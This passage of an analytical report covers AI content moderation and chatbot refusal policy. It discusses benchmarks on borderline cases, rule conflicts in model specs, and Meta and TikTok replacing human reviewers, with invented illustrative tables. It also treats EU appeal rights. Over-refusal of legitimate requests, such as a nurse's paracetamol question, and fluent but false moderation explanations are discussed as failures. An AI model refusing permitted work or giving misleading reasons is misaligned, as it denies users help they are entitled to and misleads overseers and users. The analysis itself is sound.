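The last two rows matter most for borderline cases. The researchers deliberately made more than half of the cases impossible to decide without knowing the audience or the purpose. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized this in only 4–13% of such cases, depending on the subject, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 33–54%. The models treated the rest as cases they could decide. Giving models the relevant rules as a structured list improved their F1 by at most 5.5 points and made GPT-5.4 worse. Prompting them to reason step by step helped even less. Newer models may well do better, but these results are from 2026 and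 include leading systems, so they are a serious problem for automating every borderline case.

Lu and colleagues relied on experts as well as models to label their own benchmark. GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 each labeled every case twice, and experts reviewed every case on which the four votes disagreed. Of these 1,161 cases, the experts revised about 440 (38%) and removed another 86 that they could not settle from the evidence. They also audited a random sample of 300 cases with unanimous votes.

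### Why rules run out

Some failures come from vague terms. Willner and Chakrabarti found that if a hate speech policy didn't list the groups it protected, a model might leave out gender or add hobbyists. They recommend defining each important term, then listing what a category excludes before what it includes. But a definition can rely on another term that is just as hard to apply. Their sample policy excludes "reclaimed slurs" from its definition of a slur, and whether a slur is reclaimed can depend on who is using it. They also admit that policies written this way become long, repetitive and hard for people to read.

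Other failures come from conflicts between rules. In Mu and colleagues' example policy, the chatbot should comply with requests about recovery from self-harm and decline requests for self-harm instructions. A graphic account of recovery can also contain instructions, so the two rules conflict. Adding exceptions to the policy may resolve this conflict, but each exception can conflict with another rule.

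No policy can foresee every case either. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), Anthropic replaced its earlier document partly because Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to new situations. The new one relies more on explaining the reasons for a rule. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to show good judgment in unfamiliar situations. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Claude should assume good intent and explain, for safety's sake, but should hesitate more if asked for instructions for making such a gas at home. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that some firm rules remain, such as a ban on helping with biological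 weapons.

Principles cover unexpected cases better than a list does, but they return discretion to the model, which Mu and colleagues were trying to avoid. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company still publishes detailed rules for its models' behavior. Greater intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it can't determine which values should take priority when they conflict. And if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate about what a model should refuse. OpenAI compares its document to a constitution that also needs something like case law, with explicit rulings on cases the original text didn't anticipate.

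### From a disputed request to a revised rule

A hypothetical example shows how such a ruling could work. A user pastes in the forum post about recovering from self-harm and asks a chatbot to edit it for a support group. One model applies the rule on recovery and helps, while another applies the rule on instructions and refuses. Because the models disagree, the request goes to a person.

The policy owner asks a clinician which details could help a reader copy the method, and then rules that the chatbot should edit the story but leave those details out. The new clause follows Willner and Chakrabarti's format:

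- **Not a violation:** editing or discussing a person's account of past self-harm, including what led to it, how it felt and how they recovered.
- **A violation:** supplying or keeping details of tools, amounts or steps that would let a reader copy the method, even in a story of recovery.
- **If a request contains both:** help with the rest, omit the details and explain why.

The ruling now covers thousands of similar requests, but only if models apply the clause as its writers would. To test this, the team writes 200 new requests. Half are realistic recovery stories that the chatbot should edit, and the other half use a story to disguise a request for a method.

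| Made-up results | Old policy | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery stories edited, out of 100 | 58 | 94 | 91 |
| Disguised requests for a method declined, out of 100 | 97 | 88 | 96 |

The first revision helps many more people but lets nine more disguised requests through. The policy owner reads the 12 failures, sees that most are requests for a realistic fictional diary, and adds that the clause applies to fiction too. Under the second revision, the chatbot edits 33 more recovery stories than under the old policy and lets through only one more disguised request. But the owner has now seen these test requests, so the team needs fresh ones to confirm the result. It should also rerun its older gold set in case the new clause has changed verdicts on other subjects.

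A classifier that reads the policy with each item, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can use the new clause at once, but a chatbot trained with deliberative alignment has learned the old text and would need more training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models can lag behind its written rules. It has published a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that covers as many of the rules as possible with a few examples each. The tests are useful for spotting a rule that models misread, but testing a single disputed clause requires many more borderline examples.

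### Who makes the ruling

At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of the spec. OpenAI reports that staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. That is encouraging, though employees of one company probably disagree less than its users do.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of several sensitive prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The model's earlier training on human preferences may have raised that figure. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which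 include some of the areas where refusals are most contested.

The company tried two ways of turning these answers into new rules. In the first, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and tested them. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed the changes. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. This is only one example, but it supports having a person draft the clause even when a model has found the dispute, though the automated method can handle far more responses.

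OpenAI staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. They reasonably argued that the study recorded people's preferences on individual prompts, and that participants did not necessarily consider wider effects such as mass political persuasion. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it required them all to read English.

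Anthropic's process relies more on specialists. Two staff members were the lead writers of its 2026 constitution, and the company consulted outside experts in fields including law, philosophy and psychology. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) also lists "several Claude models" among its authors. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) notes that the 84-page document names Claude as its main audience, while OpenAI wrote the Model Spec mainly for people. A model can usefully point out ambiguous wording. But if models help write the rules, apply them and grade the results, people have to check at least one of those steps independently.

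Different parts of a ruling need different people. In the self-harm example, a clinician knows better than a public panel which details would help someone copy a method. Clinical training doesn't settle how to weigh a survivor's freedom to describe the experience against the risk to a vulnerable reader, and the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had different priorities. A broad sample of the public can show how people weigh the two. The policy owner then has to decide, and correct the clause if it fails. OpenAI released the participants' responses from its public exercise, so outsiders can compare what people wanted with what the company decided. Publishing the disputed cases and the reasons for each ruling would let outsiders challenge the decisions too.

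## Platforms that cut human reviewers, and the right to appeal

Meta and TikTok are cutting human reviewers and giving more of their work to AI. This is the largest test so far of what happens when fewer people check a model's labels, though the companies hold most of the results. The cuts also make appeals more important, because an appeal may be the only time a person checks the model's label.

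### Meta's test results and its employees' accounts

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy the new systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. AI would take over work such as pursuing scammers and drug sellers who keep changing tactics, and doing repetitive reviews of graphic content, which could spare reviewers some distress. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to grant an appeal over a disabled account or make a report to the police.

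In Meta's early results, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams while reducing the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. But these violations are mostly clear-cut. A page that imitates a shop to steal passwords is a scam whatever the reviewer's values, so catching it is weak evidence that AI can judge satire or a graphic account of recovering from self-harm.

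Language models had already taken over more than half of all human review requests at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. Meta was aiming for nine in ten on some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources thought the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denied this.

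On November 25, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who called the result "a mess". They said that the AI often removed posts it should have left up and handled nuance badly, especially in languages other than English, and that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected (summarized in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

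Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. It added that people can appeal.

Neither Meta nor the employees have published enough to settle the matter. The employees gave no error rates, and they have reason to be critical because their colleagues are losing their jobs. Meta has just as strong a reason to defend the change, and it has not published the tests behind its percentages.

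### How both accounts could be true

Suppose human reviewers and an AI system each remove 10,000 posts, 9,000 of them in widely used languages:

| | Wrong removals by people | Wrong removals by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 posts in widely used languages | 900 (10%) | 720 (8%) |
| 1,000 posts in other languages | 100 (10%) | 150 (15%) |
| All 10,000 posts | 1,000 (10%) | 870 (8.7%) |

In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta could truthfully report the average even though an employee who handles complaints in one of those languages would be right to say the system had become worse. The safety models did so badly in Arabic and Hindi that this possibility should be taken seriously. An average also counts removing a joke the same as removing a video that documents an attack on civilians.

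Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, so roughly one in 11 of its actions on Facebook was a mistake. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives wrong removals as less than 0.1% of all content posted in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because Meta removes only a small share of posts. But people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and a limit of 0.1% would allow 200 million wrong removals among 200 billion posts.

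Meta estimates precision by having people label samples of the content it has acted against. Two people may review an item, with a third to break a tie, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This is a sensible check on wrong removals, but it can't count harmful posts that stayed up. It also can't show whether AI does better than people, because the samples mix decisions by both. A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period.

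The main evidence about missed content is prevalence, roughly the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. For nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The drop could be a success for automation, but Meta had also said in March that AI would help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the model that measures prevalence misses the same posts as the model that enforces the rules, the estimate will omit those posts too.

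Human labels can also distort prevalence estimates. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise by about half in late 2025. Meta attributed this to changes in reviewers' training and procedures that affected how they labeled the samples.

A fair test would have the AI and the reviewers it replaces judge the same posts, including a random sample of posts that stayed up. People who know the language and have not seen either verdict would decide the correct answers. Meta would then publish missed violations and false alarms separately for each language and type of violation, along with how long it takes to correct a mistake. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing its models with its most experienced reviewers before deployment, so the company may already have much of this data.

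The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, also urge Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders can see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They make this request in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), where they welcome the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages.

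### TikTok's 97%

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it planned to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, saying it was concentrating the work in fewer places and making more use of technology. The company says automation already does most of the work. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated detection.

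Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, objects that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including terrorism, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children. TikTok's own figures are consistent with her objection, since the remaining 3% could be as many as 5.6 million videos in three months.

The 97% is also a poor measure of whether TikTok can do without these moderators, because it covers only videos that TikTok removed. Suppose software removes 970,000 videos, and moderators find another 30,000 that it missed. The automated share is 97%. If TikTok then cuts its moderators and they find only 10,000, the automated share rises to 99%, which a company could present as progress even though 20,000 more harmful videos have stayed up.

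### What appeals reveal and what they miss

When a user appeals a removal and a human reviewer decides the post was acceptable, the platform gains a human label on an item its system got wrong. Appeals can therefore catch errors the system made with high confidence, which a rule that sends only uncertain cases to people would miss. The user may also supply context the model lacked, such as that a video comes from a news report or that the user's own community has reclaimed a slur.

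But the users choose which mistakes the platform hears about. Many never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can, don't expect it to work or can't argue their case in a language the platform handles well. In this made-up example, the system is twice as bad in the smaller language, but users of that language appeal less often:

| | Main language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
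| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of wrong removals that users appeal | 20% | 5% |
| Mistakes that appeals reveal | 200 | 100 |
| Mistakes that stay hidden | 800 | 1,900 |

This assumes that the people who decide appeals are always right. Even then, a platform that counted successful appeals would conclude that its system worked better in the smaller language.

Wrongly allowed content leads to even fewer corrections, because its author has no reason to complain. Other users can report it, but reports don't guarantee a better decision. Harrison Dupré mentions Futurism's own findings that Meta failed to remove AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users reported them. Random audits can find wrongly allowed content that nobody reports.

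Platforms can also use appeal decisions to train their next moderation model. According to heise, the Financial Times found that Meta had trained its moderation models partly on reviewers' past appeal decisions. Reversals give the model examples of acceptable posts that it might have removed, and rejected appeals give it examples of similar-looking posts that are not acceptable.

A platform that trained only on appeals would have skewed data, though. Suppose that in the main language, 2% of the users whose posts did break the rules also appeal. That adds 180 appeals to the 200 from users whose posts were acceptable, so 53% of appealed posts are acceptable, compared with 10% of all removed posts. A model trained on these labels without correction could become far too lenient. Weighting the labels can correct for this, as in active learning, but the platform doesn't control who appeals, so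 it would have to estimate each post's chance of being appealed by checking a random sample of removals.

The labels are also less independent if reviewers see the model's decision first and tend to defer to it. Rejected appeals will then train the next model to repeat the old one's mistakes. Cutting the staff who decide appeals could make this worse, because the remaining reviewers would have less time to question the model's decisions.

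Someone whose request a chatbot refuses usually has no comparable way to appeal. They can reword the request, click a thumbs-down button or try another chatbot, but nobody has to reconsider the refusal or give a reason for it. Rewording often works for a harmless request, so a single mistaken refusal may do less harm than a deleted post or a disabled account. But when users reword or give up, the developer gets no corrected label. If a nurse gives up on a question about paracetamol, there is little record that the refusal was wrong, and nobody challenges the training that caused it.

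### What EU law requires

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. Its main rule on human review, Article 20(6), bars platforms from leaving complaints about their decisions entirely to automated tools. Staff with suitable qualifications must supervise how each complaint is decided.

The rule applies only once a user complains, so a platform can still remove a post without human review. Users can complain free of charge for at least six months after the platform informs them of its decision. They can challenge the removal or demotion of a post, the suspension of an account or the loss of income from their content. Someone who reported content as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the law covers some mistakes that the original poster would never raise.

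Article 20(6) is therefore broader than Meta's public commitment, which lists appeals over disabled accounts as an example of a decision for people but doesn't promise the same for single posts. But the article's term "supervision" is vague. It could mean less than a person reading every complaint from the beginning, and the article doesn't specify how much time or independence the staff must have. A reviewer who accepts hundreds of AI suggestions a day might satisfy its wording without adding much judgment.

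Other articles require platforms to disclose how they use automation and give users somewhere else to go:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 15(1) | Yearly reports on complaints, reversals and the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools |
| 16(6) and 17(3) | Telling users when automation played a part in a decision |
| 20(4) | Reversing a decision without undue delay when a complaint shows it was wrong |
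| 21 | Access to an independent dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide |
| 42(2) | Accuracy figures and moderation staff for each official EU language, from very large platforms |

The last of these duties comes closest to requiring the data that would settle the argument over Meta. It would not cover every language in that argument, since Arabic and Hindi, for example, are not official languages of any EU country. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and dispute bodies unless their platforms are very large.

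The dispute bodies' decisions do not bind the platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, takes cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, including content that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Because it is independent, its rulings could be a useful check on the platforms' labels.

Article 20(6) does not cover the labeling of training data. Its duty of human review applies only to decisions on complaints, and a training label does not itself remove a post or create a decision that a user could complain about. This holds even if labeling examples for a platform's own classifier counts as content moderation, as it arguably might under the Act's broad definition. A platform could have a model make every label in its training set and still comply, as long as qualified staff supervised the decisions on complaints. Bad labels still matter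 indirectly, because they worsen the error rates that the platform has to report.

An ordinary chatbot refusal also appears to fall outside Article 20. The article applies to online platforms, which store what users provide and make it public at their request, and a private chat is not public. Users therefore have more say under European law when a platform deletes their comment than when a chatbot refuses to answer their question.

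### Accuracy and legitimacy

The law's concern with complaints and reasons reflects a wider argument about what makes moderation good. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that researchers focus too much on accuracy and that platforms need legitimacy. A platform has legitimacy when users have good reason to accept its power over what they post, even when a decision goes against them.

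Huang divides cases into easy and hard ones. An easy case has a clear answer, so the platform should reach it quickly, accurately and openly. A hard case involves complicated facts or a conflict of values, and people may reasonably disagree about the correct decision. A decision in a hard case is legitimate if the platform gives good reasons and lets the people affected take part. Courts work in much the same way, giving the losing party a hearing and a written explanation even when the judges disagree. By Huang's count, the US Supreme Court decided 43 free speech cases in the 20 years to June 2024, and at least one justice dissented in 26 of them.

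He also thinks perfect accuracy would be undesirable. To measure it, a global platform would need one correct answer for every post, which would mean imposing one set of values on users from very different cultures. He would rather use language models to separate hard cases from easy ones, explain decisions, find context for human reviewers and help users take part. He expected the models' cost and slowness to limit their advantage on easy cases, but Meta has since moved much of this work to them, which weakens that part of his argument.

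Someone who cares more about accuracy can reply that a model can also make mistakes when separating easy cases from hard ones. A hard case that the model mistakes for an easy one gets a quick verdict and no hearing. In the RuleSafe-VL tests, even leading models often failed to notice that a case lacked the information needed to decide it. A platform that relied on such a model to pick out hard cases would give many of them the treatment Huang reserves for easy ones.

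Explanations can also be wrong, as many of the model's critiques in Constitutional AI were. A fluent explanation might persuade a user to accept a removal even if it isn't the real reason for it, which would make the platform look more legitimate than it is. A hearing also does little to reassure people whose language the system misreads twice as often as everyone else's. They would be more likely to accept the platform's authority if the system were equally accurate across groups.

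Huang is right that no accuracy score can determine who should decide a question of values, but as the reply correctly points out, a platform has to find those questions before it can treat them differently. Appeals are one way to find them without relying on the model's judgment. If a platform removes someone's account of recovering from self-harm, the author can object, and a person then has to consider whether the rule fits the case.
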